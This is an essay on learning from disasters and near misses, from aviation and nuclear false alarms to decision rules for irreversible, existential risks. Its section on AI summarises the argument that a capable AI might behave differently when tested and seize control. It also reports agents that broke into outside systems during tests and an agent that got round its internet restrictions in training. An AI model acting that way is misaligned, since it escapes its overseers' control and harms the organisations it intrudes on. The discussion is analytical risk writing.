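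The investigation also found that six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped hitting the same mountain on the same approach. They reported it through United's new confidential scheme, and the airline warned its other pilots and told the FAA. But as NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) explains, there was no accepted way to get such a warning to everyone else quickly. In response, the FAA paid for a national scheme in which pilots and controllers could report their own mistakes without punishment, and had NASA run it as a neutral party. In its first twenty years, the scheme handled more than 338,000 reports and issued over 2,500 alerts.

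The long-run figures are impressive. In research that MIT News (2024), in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, describes, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated a passenger's chance of dying per boarding, worldwide:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
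| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century. That figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from investigating crashes. Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and rigorous work by bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB. Some of the technology might have arrived without those investigations.

Learning from accidents also does not work equally well everywhere. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023. African states completed 19 per cent, and Africa also has the highest accident rate. But higher completion does not always go with a lower accident rate. The former Soviet countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed the highest share, at 81 per cent, and their accident rate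 is still well above the world average.

### Wildavsky's defence of mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argues that societies should deal with most dangers by trial and error. He contrasts anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which means coping with harm after it occurs and learning from it. He usually prefers resilience, but accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

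He argues first that people can imagine far more disasters than will ever happen and can't tell in advance which ones to prepare for. If they try to guard against all of them, they use up money and effort that would have helped them cope with the disaster that does occur. They also lose the benefits of whatever they forbid, including safety benefits, because the same thing is often dangerous in one way and protective in another. A new drug, for example, may poison some patients and save many more.

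Wildavsky had made much of this argument in a letter after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he attacks the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find the faults by using the early ones. If fewer people try new things, more faults go uncorrected.

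The book also describes a "rule of sacrifice", according to which the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. In a market, for instance, some firms fail, others take over their customers, and the economy adapts. A government that protected every firm from failure would leave the economy less able to cope with change.

This argument holds only if the part that fails is small enough for the rest to survive. Wildavsky makes the same point in a passage quoted in Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), where he recommends sampling the unknown "in small doses". Ten years before he wrote that passage, he had covered the opposite case in an essay with Sanford Weiner. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) says that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties "from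 which we could not recover".

His more explicit test is less helpful. As Short reports it, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can both predict well what will change and know what to do about it. An unprecedented threat to humanity usually fails on both counts, so the test favours resilience, even though humanity can't recover from extinction. A rule for such threats must account for the size of the possible loss as well as how much people know.

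In the letter, Wildavsky mocks excessive caution by comparing it to a gangster-film threat, "your first mistake will be your last." The threat is an absurd description of the steam engine, but it accurately describes an existential risk. He also writes that "if experience is unsafe, only theory is left", as a warning about how little evidence people would then have. The collider reviews show that this warning is fair. They had to rely on theory for the most dangerous outcomes, and so needed long chains of argument that nobody could test directly.

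Short also thinks Wildavsky goes too far when he infers that, because society has become safer despite a steady supply of new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that public health improved partly because governments monitored it more actively than Wildavsky would have liked. The inference has a further problem when the loss is terminal, because a technology can make people safer every year until it kills them all. Katzman (1988), in a review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, admits that pessimists might say it is too early to judge nuclear weapons and engineered microbes.

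Much of Wildavsky's case still holds. Precaution has drawbacks, and it can go wrong on a large scale. He feared that large organisations would prepare uniformly for the wrong danger and leave nothing in reserve for the real one. A single world plan for preventing extinction could fail in the same way, which is a reason to have several.

### When nobody is left to investigate

Suppose everyone alive had been aboard Flight 514. The wreckage would have held the same evidence, but no investigators would have been left to examine it and no pilots to use a clearer chart. The United crew's escape would still have provided the vital information, but people would have had to use it before Flight 514 crashed.

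When the first failure may be the last, we also can't compare institutions by how often they fail. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while the others had 2.55. Passengers and regulators can see the difference, and an airline with a bad record can copy one with a good record or go out of business. No laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has caused human extinction, so on that measure the most careless laboratory has the same record as the most careful one. Their records would differ only after one of them had caused an extinction, when nobody would be left to learn from it. Laboratories may differ in smaller accidents, so it is very important to know whether those predict the large ones.

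Trial and error can also break down well short of extinction. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, explain why it works badly for some environmental hazards. A "trial" may cover the whole globe, as when industry releases a gas into the atmosphere. The damage may be irreversible. And the results may come in very slowly: it took about 25 years for persuasive evidence to accumulate that the pesticide DDT was harmful. By then people had been using it for 25 years. (What it is worth to wait for information before doing something irreversible is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

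Morone and Woodhouse found that the United States had regulated such hazards fairly intelligently, though they had expected to find that it had botched the job. Regulators tried to limit the damage from mistakes they couldn't foresee, sometimes assumed the worst, and tested suspect substances early instead of waiting for people to fall ill. At Three Mile Island, the managers, maintenance workers, operators and designers had all made errors, yet people within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1 per cent of their usual yearly background radiation. Morone and Woodhouse concede that the country may also have been lucky, or that some harm may not yet have appeared.

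Limiting the damage is the most interesting of these strategies because it can make trial and error possible again. A reactor's containment building makes more of the operators' mistakes survivable, so investigators can study them. Food stores that would carry some people through several years without harvests might likewise make a catastrophe that darkened the sky survivable. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, argues that neither risk analysis nor resilience is inherently unsuited to unlikely catastrophes, and that people have applied both badly. That seems right for catastrophes that leave survivors, but no food store would help against the vacuum collapse that critics of the colliders feared.

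### Reading a lucky escape

If nobody can learn from the disaster itself, perhaps people can learn from near misses. The aviation reporting scheme relies on near misses, which are much more common than crashes. But people can learn from a near miss only if they recognise it as one.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. They argue that managers count such events as successes.

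In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and contractors judged the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. One group read that the mission went well. Another read that the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft still worked because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third read that the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Although the manager made the same decisions in every version, participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the unlucky one much lower.

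A second set of experiments tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was very likely. If they drove through it, the rover had a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Dillon and Tinsley told some of them that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, which the two later wrote with Peter Madsen (*Harvard Business Review*, 2011), reports that about three-quarters of the people who knew of the earlier escapes chose to drive, against 13 per cent of the others. Both groups put the chance of failure at 40 per cent, but the people who knew of the escapes were more comfortable with it.

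A lucky escape can be evidence of safety when the risk is uncertain. If an engineer doesn't know whether a storm has a 40 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of wrecking the rover, three safe drives should shift the odds by a factor of about four towards the lower figure. By the same reasoning, humanity's long survival is evidence against a high natural extinction rate. The participants, however, knew the risk and didn't revise their estimate of it, so they were mistaken to behave as if it had fallen.

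Later experiments found that people's response to an escape depends on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a cruise during hurricane season and an oil rig in a storm's path. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that *almost* occurred took more precautions. The pattern held among people with different amounts of real experience of such hazards.

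The participants made these choices in imaginary situations, but there are also real cases. Insulating foam had come off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece of it fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. The board that investigated the loss found that NASA managers had come to treat the foam as a maintenance problem because the shuttle kept landing safely.

Aviation's remedy is to require people to report an event however it ended, and to have someone else read the report. A pilot who has just missed a mountain may credit her own skill, while an analyst who has read forty similar reports is more likely to look for an error in the chart.

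### The night the satellites reported an attack

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet satellites watching American missile fields. A siren sounded, and a screen displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile. Over the next few minutes, the system reported four more.

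The false alarm came when relations between the superpowers were worse than they had been for years. Earlier that month, on 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He could not launch anything himself, but his superiors would have only minutes to decide what to do, and they would rely on what he said.

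He told them it was a false alarm. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. He also didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing, although it would not have detected real missiles yet. He was far from certain and could only wait to see whether anything arrived.

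No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rising missiles. Soviet engineers changed the system, and Petrov was reprimanded for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that he thought another officer would have passed the warning on as genuine.

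The story can be read as a success, in which a human check in the Soviet system worked and others would have followed it, or as a near miss, in which the outcome depended on who was on duty. We can't tell which reading is right, because no one knows what the leadership would have done with a different report.

The learning loop worked only partly here. The engineers found the cause and fixed it, but the Soviet military kept the incident secret, and the world heard about it only in the 1990s. United's warning had reached the regulator but not TWA, and the United States and the Soviet Union were not even trying to share their warnings.

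In November 1979, a test tape made the computers of the North American air defence command (NORAD) show a large Soviet attack. The command set up a separate testing site to prevent a repeat, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, examines both failures.

### From close calls to probabilities

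Analysts usually turn events like these into a probability by multiplying. They estimate how often a dangerous event begins and then the chance that it passes each stage on the way to war. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, does this for crises like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). His calculation has four factors:

yearly risk of full nuclear war = (rate of triggering events) × (chance that one becomes a major crisis) × (chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon) × (chance that this leads to full nuclear war).

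Hellman gets his first two factors by counting. He finds three triggering events in fifty years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three became a major crisis, so the second factor is 1/3. Multiplying them gives 0.02, or one major crisis every fifty years. He had to guess the last two factors, and can only suggest a range of 10 to 50 per cent for each. His estimate therefore ranges from 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02 per cent a year, to 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent a year. This 25-fold spread comes entirely from the two guessed factors.

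Airline analysts can estimate from past accidents how often an accident is fatal. IATA recorded an average of 44 accidents a year from 2021 to 2025, of which six were fatal, or roughly one in seven. An analyst of nuclear war would have to guess how often a close call leads to war, because none has so far and the number of close calls is unknown.

More close calls would help less than one might expect. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues for the London institute Chatham House, describes thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they think somebody came near to using nuclear weapons. If each had carried a 1 in 3 chance of war, the world would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of getting through all thirteen, so the average risk per incident was almost certainly lower than 1 in 3. If we apply the same standard as for the survival record, a 10 per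 cent chance of coming through, the upper limit is about 16 per cent per incident.

Thirteen incidents in the 81 years since 1945 is 0.16 a year. Multiplying that rate by the limit of 16 per cent for each incident gives a yearly risk of up to 2.6 per cent, which is almost exactly the limit that follows from 81 years without a nuclear war, ignoring close calls. If historians found thirteen more incidents, the limit for each would fall to about 8 per cent, because the world would have survived twice as many. But the number of incidents a year would also double, so the yearly limit would hardly change.

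We can't tell from a longer list of close calls alone whether the world is in great danger or has good safeguards. The list shows that events have often moved towards war, and also that something has stopped them every time. To learn more, we have to judge how close each incident came to war. Bostrom cites two judgements of the danger by exceptionally well-informed men. President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even", and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly thought it absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

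The chance of escalation also depends on the circumstances, so an average over thirteen incidents may not be accurate for any of them. A false alarm on a quiet day is probably much less dangerous than the same alarm during a crisis, when officers expect an attack.

Close calls are much better at showing people what to repair than at showing how likely a war is. People can see that a test tape should not be able to imitate a real attack, or that an early-warning system should have a second source of information, without knowing the probability of war. That probability matters when a government has to decide how much to give up for greater safety, such as when it considers taking missiles off high alert.

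### When a small disaster is a good guide to a large one

Smaller disasters have an advantage over near misses because people can measure the harm they did. Scientists can also use them to estimate how often larger disasters happen, as they do with the record of meteor impacts. But to assess the risk, they also need to know how much harm a larger disaster would do.

In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke thousands of windows and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass. The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across. It also produced a shock wave, but most of the species it wiped out lived far beyond the reach of the blast and died because dust and soot in the upper atmosphere blocked sunlight and food chains collapsed. People in Chelyabinsk learned to stay away from windows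 when they see a bright flash, which is good advice for a small impact but would not help anyone survive the loss of sunlight and food after a much larger one.

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki similarly can't show us all the effects of a much larger nuclear war. Doctors learned a great deal from them about burns and radiation sickness. But the smoke from those two cities had no noticeable effect on the world's climate, whereas smoke from a hundred burning cities might. Hiroshima could also get help from the rest of Japan, but after an all-out war, places that might have sent doctors would need them at home.

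Outside help is easy to overlook because it is present in nearly every disaster people have studied. It is one reason losses don't grow in proportion to the size of the event. Another is that failures can become connected. Short points out that backup systems, which Wildavsky values, protect people only if the backup and the original fail independently. A hospital generator protects well against a local power cut, but it runs for only a few days before somebody has to deliver more fuel. If a whole continent has lost power, the outage may also stop the delivery.

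Past experience can also be a weaker guide when the context changes, even if the size of the event doesn't. Morone and Woodhouse report that by 1988 scientists had done thousands of experiments with spliced genes without any known harm to health. This was good evidence about the safety of laboratory experiments, but weaker evidence about industrial vats, and weaker still about microbes released deliberately to eat oil spills. Governments learned a lot about natural respiratory viruses from COVID-19, but someone designing a weapon could study the same lessons and look for a way around them.

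A small disaster is a good guide to a large one when the same process does the damage in both and the survivors of the small one did not depend on help that the large one would remove. Investigators can partly test this by using small events to predict a medium-sized one before it happens. If the prediction fails, something changes with scale; if it succeeds, that is encouraging, although the change may appear only in larger events. For example, a burning city can create its own wind, which nobody could have discovered by studying larger and larger bonfires.

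### Does AI development have one decisive attempt?

People who work on artificial intelligence also disagree about whether humanity will be able to learn by trial and error how to control an AI much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it will not.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI at the point where a system becomes able to kill everyone or escape human control for good. Before that point, developers can retrain a system if tests show that it behaves badly. After it, a bad failure leaves nobody able to retrain the system. Developers can therefore test their methods safely only before that point, but the methods have to work after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on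 the ground but cannot retrieve if it fails on the way to Mars.

They argue that even if people learn from the earlier tests, the decisive case differs in the most important respect, which is that the AI has an opportunity to seize control. A weak AI has no such opportunity, even if it would take one, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would behave if it had the opportunity. More tests of the same kind don't remove this difference. A capable AI might also be able to tell a test from the real thing and act differently, whereas a mountain poses the same hazard to an aircraft on a practice flight as on any other.

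AI developers have defended the opposite approach. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued for deploying less powerful systems first and learning from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) went further, describing the arrival of very capable AI as a continuous process with no single decisive moment. On this view, each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before, so the lessons from one carry over to the next.

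Releasing AI systems gradually resembles the approach Wildavsky favoured, since it samples the unknown in small doses. The two sides disagree about whether the doses stay small. If capability rises in modest steps, an AI might first attempt something seriously harmful while it is still too weak to succeed, and people would survive to investigate the near miss. If capability rises in a large step, or if a system waits until it is likely to succeed, the near miss might never come. Gradual release doesn't guarantee modest steps in capability either, because developers train and use systems internally before the public sees them.

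Events in 2026 provided some evidence that AI developers respond to smaller failures. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation of the OpenAI incident in August. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

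This looks much like the aviation loop, with an incident, an outside investigation, a published account and a change of practice. The companies treated the incidents as signs of something worse, although the damage was limited enough that they could have counted them as successes. This is evidence against the view that commercial pressure would lead developers to ignore every warning short of a catastrophe.

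But Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this, because their argument allows for any number of such failures before the decisive point, including ones that people correct. In each of these cases, the victims could still report what had happened, and the developers could still switch the agents off. Both sides expected failures like these, so the cases do little to show which side is right.

In September another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company stopped the run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models. This incident can also be read in two ways. A defender of gradual deployment can say that failure again led to correction, as it did when the first ground-warning devices gave too little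 notice. A critic can say that the summer's repairs did not carry over to a slightly different situation, as with the American alarm of 1980, and that repairs may also fail to carry over to the decisive case.

Predictions would provide better evidence. Before each new model, developers could write down how they expect it to fail, based only on earlier models, and outsiders could check whether they were right. Repeated bad surprises would suggest that lessons don't carry over even between neighbouring generations. If the predictions kept proving accurate, that would strengthen the case for gradual deployment, although they would all concern models that people could still correct.

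## Irreversible loss and the value of keeping options open

When a mistake would be final, people can sometimes postpone the decision and learn something first. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out what such a delay is worth. Their method also applies to dangerous technologies, provided the delay brings the right kind of information.

### What waiting is worth

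Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that people should be more reluctant to develop a natural area irreversibly if they may later learn more about what they would lose. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what people might discover in the forest. If it keeps the forest now, it can still clear it later, but it cannot undo the clearing. An analyst who compares clearing the forest now with keeping it forever leaves out the choice to keep it for now, find out more and then decide.

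Quasi-option value is the extra value of delaying an irreversible act when the delay will bring information. It equals the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice people could commit to today.

Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it would also cause a loss of 200 in the second period. (The numbers are invented.)

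- Adopting it now and for good is worth 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 200) = 0.
- Never adopting it is worth 0.
- Waiting one period, finding out whether it is dangerous and adopting it only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Someone who considered only the first two choices would have no reason to prefer either. Waiting gives up the benefit of the first period but removes the danger, and its quasi-option value is 9. It would be worth paying up to 9 for the research that makes waiting useful.

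The example assumes that people who adopt the technology can't drop it in time. If they could use it for one period, learn the truth and drop it before it did any harm, adopting it at once would be worth 10 + 9 = 19, and they would have no reason to wait.

### When only use would reveal the danger

Now suppose that people could discover the danger only by using the technology and suffering the loss. They would learn nothing by waiting. Adopting the technology after the wait would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 20, so they would do better to refuse it and get 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0, the same as the other two choices, and has no quasi-option value. The OECD makes the general point that people gain nothing from a delay that cannot reduce their ignorance.

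The standard theory therefore helps with existential risks only where people can learn about the risk without suffering the disaster. Physicists were able to learn about the risk from colliders by studying cosmic rays. A laboratory that has made a new virus may have no way to find out how the virus would spread among people without releasing it.

Even when research is possible, it may miss some dangers. Suppose researchers clear every safe technology but also some dangerous ones by mistake. If the possible loss is 200, waiting for their verdict is better than refusing the technology outright only if they catch more than about 53 per cent of the dangerous ones. If the possible loss is 20,000, they must catch more than 99.5 per cent. As the possible loss grows, people need better evidence of safety before they can act on it, and for extinction the standard may be higher than any research team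 can meet.

A larger possible loss doesn't make waiting itself more valuable, because people can avoid the whole loss by refusing the technology. All they gain by waiting is the chance to use it later if it proves safe. Even with perfect research and a possible loss of 20,000, that chance is worth only 9. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh suggests that economists might call humanity's long-term potential the "option value of species survival". That is a reasonable name for everything people could still choose to do, which is different from the value of waiting and much larger.

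Quasi-option value may be fairly small in ordinary cases. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than conventional questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The OECD adds that few such studies exist.

People may also be able to adopt a technology gradually. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions change when people can choose how much to develop, not just whether to develop. A small trial might supply the missing information. If a trial at one-hundredth of full scale brings one-hundredth of the benefit and risks one-hundredth of the loss, then running it first and adopting the technology only if it proves safe is worth 8.9, almost as much as perfect research.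 If even a small trial could cause the full loss, the same plan is worth −10.9. Testing a new heater in a few houses puts only those houses at risk, but a contagious virus that escapes from a small laboratory can spread as far as one from a large laboratory.

### Small risks, run again and again

So far this section has covered a decision made only once. Many dangerous activities, such as keeping nuclear missiles on high alert, continue year after year, and a small yearly risk can add up to a large one.

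If the risk of disaster is p each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly risk | Risk over a century | Risk over a millennium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |

A government might reasonably accept a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe once, for example to end a crisis that carried a 1 per cent risk. That would not make the same risk acceptable as a standing policy, because in most years the government would be taking the risk with no crisis to end.

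An approval rule can fail in a similar way. Suppose a regulator allows any experiment with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, because it considers that risk negligible. After a thousand experiments at that limit, humanity would have had only a 37 per cent chance of surviving, even though the regulator followed its rule every time. A better rule would limit the total risk from all experiments. To keep that risk below 1 per cent over a century, for example, the yearly risk would have to average less than about 1 in 10,000.

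Losses from house fires accumulate, but the households that escape keep paying for the fire service. Human extinction would leave no survivors, so no later run of good years could offset the loss.

People also can't count on learning from experience in time that the yearly risk is too high. Suppose they don't know whether it is 0.1 or 1 per cent. Ten safe years would shift the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.1, because ten safe years are likely in either case.

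The same arithmetic applies when many people act separately. If each of a thousand laboratories has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of publishing instructions for a dangerous weapon, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that even a very unwise decision becomes likely once enough people can each make it alone. Secrecy remains an option only if every laboratory refrains from publishing.

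The total depends heavily on whether the risk stays constant. If the risk were 10 per cent this century and then halved in every later century, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. With a constant risk, however small, that chance is zero. A measure that lowers the risk permanently can therefore do far more good than one that makes a single year safe.

### Rules for irreversible harm

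The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle. A mild version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version does not specify how much a government should spend or which threats it should spend the money on.

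The strong version of the precautionary principle, which Wildavsky attacked, forbids any action that isn't guaranteed to be harmless. This can rule out both an action and its alternative. For example, nobody can guarantee that either using a new vaccine or going without it is harmless.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). The first is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. In the two-period example, people keep this option by giving up the benefit of 10 in the first period. The second principle is that when an outcome could be catastrophic, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case.

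The option principle is more useful than a general call for caution because it tells regulators to make sacrifices to keep an option open only as long as they expect to learn something by doing so. A moratorium with no research programme would therefore be hard to justify on these grounds. But for the same reason, the principle offers little protection against a danger that only use would reveal, so Sunstein needs his catastrophe principle for such dangers.

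Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time only moves forward, as Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility*. People also use the word more narrowly, to mean either a loss of flexibility, which is what option value measures, or the loss of something unique. A government that lets a species of frog die out might lose very little flexibility, yet many people would still think it had lost something irreplaceable. Human extinction is irreversible in both of these narrower senses. Option theory deals only with the loss of flexibility, so it can't fully explain why extinction would be bad.

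Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two-period example, the worst result of adopting the technology immediately is 10 + 10 − 200 = −180. The worst result of refusing it is 0, so maximin rules out adopting it immediately. This would be true even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, because the rule doesn't depend on probability.

The maximin rule, which favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad, may be sensible when nobody has any idea of the probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, thought it suited only unusual situations in which people can't estimate the probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and could face intolerable outcomes from the other choices. Some decisions about existential risk fit that description. A physics experiment that would satisfy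 curiosity but might destroy the Earth comes close to fitting it. A technology that could cure many diseases does not, because refusing it would mean giving up a large benefit.

Maximin also fails when every option could lead to extinction. If a government doesn't develop a way to deflect asteroids, the Earth remains exposed to a large impact. If it does, somebody might use the technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. The worst outcome is the same either way, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. The government has to judge which disaster is more likely, and maximin was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

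### Defence in depth

These rules are all meant for choosing whether to take a risk. Many risks are already present, and the practical question is how to stop a disaster from killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually rebuild. For a danger to cause extinction, it has to get past all three:

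p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 10, 20 and 5 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent, even though none of the three layers is close to perfect.

Halving any of the three numbers halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise working on the number that can be halved the most times for a given amount of money, rather than the one that can be lowered by the most percentage points. A five-point cut would lower g only from 20 to 15 per cent, but would lower e to zero. The cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out, so a government with a large enough budget should usually spend on all three.

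The right balance also depends on the hazard. Once a very large asteroid has struck, its effects will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 100 per cent and money spent on lowering it would be largely wasted. That money would be better spent on looking for asteroids in advance and securing food supplies. An epidemic grows from a few cases, so an early response can do much to contain it. A hostile and capable agent is harder to survive than either, because it could anticipate survival plans and search for shelters.

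This approach has a practical advantage over quasi-option value, because it doesn't require knowing in advance whether a technology is dangerous. The response and resilience layers can save people from a danger that nobody foresaw, and the survivors can then learn from it.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes into account what has already gone wrong. A food store that would fail 5 per cent of the time after an isolated crop failure might fail half the time after a nuclear war, when there may be no fuel to deliver the food and no government to distribute it. In the example above, e would then be 50 per cent and the risk of extinction would be 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

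A single underlying weakness can also affect every layer. Suppose international cooperation is equally likely to be strong or weak when a danger appears, and that each of three layers fails 10 per cent of the time when cooperation is strong and 50 per cent of the time when it is weak. Each layer then fails 30 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives a 2.7 per cent chance that all three fail, but the true figure is 6.3 per cent, because the layers tend to fail together.

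Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such weaknesses risk factors. They use the deadliest accident in aviation history to illustrate how one disaster can weaken the defences against another. In 1977, an attack on a nearby airport caused airlines to divert flights to Tenerife, where congestion forced aircraft to taxi along the runway they would use for take-off, and two of them collided. The attack had removed the usual separation between taxiing and departing planes, though it had damaged neither aircraft.

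Extra layers may also add less protection than they seem to. Some researchers have proposed permanently staffed underground refuges, but others doubt these would help much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already give humanity some chance of surviving a pandemic. The framework is also limited to extinction. Food stores and bunkers would not free people from a permanent global tyranny, and might help the tyrants survive.

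### Precaution that nobody can undo

The main objection to precaution is that it can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids committing money it could never recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly while it waits. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't show which choice is cautious.

When a new technology is delayed, people go without its benefits in the meantime. For some people the loss is permanent, such as patients who die before a treatment arrives. Bostrom acknowledges that delay looks much worse to somebody who cares a lot about people now alive, because they are constantly dying of old age and other causes. But humanity as a whole can usually recover from a delay by adopting the technology later.

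It could not do so if the delay became permanent, which would itself be an existential disaster under the 2013 definition. A natural catastrophe might also strike before people were ready for it, but humanity's survival record suggests that the natural risk over a century's delay is at most about 0.1 per cent. Judged by survival alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from the new technology by more than that.

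The calculation changes if the technology would also protect people from human-made dangers. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which technological development can raise the risk of catastrophe directly but also supplies resources and tools for protection. In a world that already has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, stopping all progress would leave the existing risks to accumulate year after year.

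Permanent surveillance is a more troubling possible drawback. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls cannot be put back in the urn because we cannot un-invent a technology.

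To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it. They could not have removed the materials from ordinary life either. Even if nearly everyone had wanted to live in peace, a few people would have destroyed cities.

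Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one such ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and the world can't reliably solve its most serious cooperation problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

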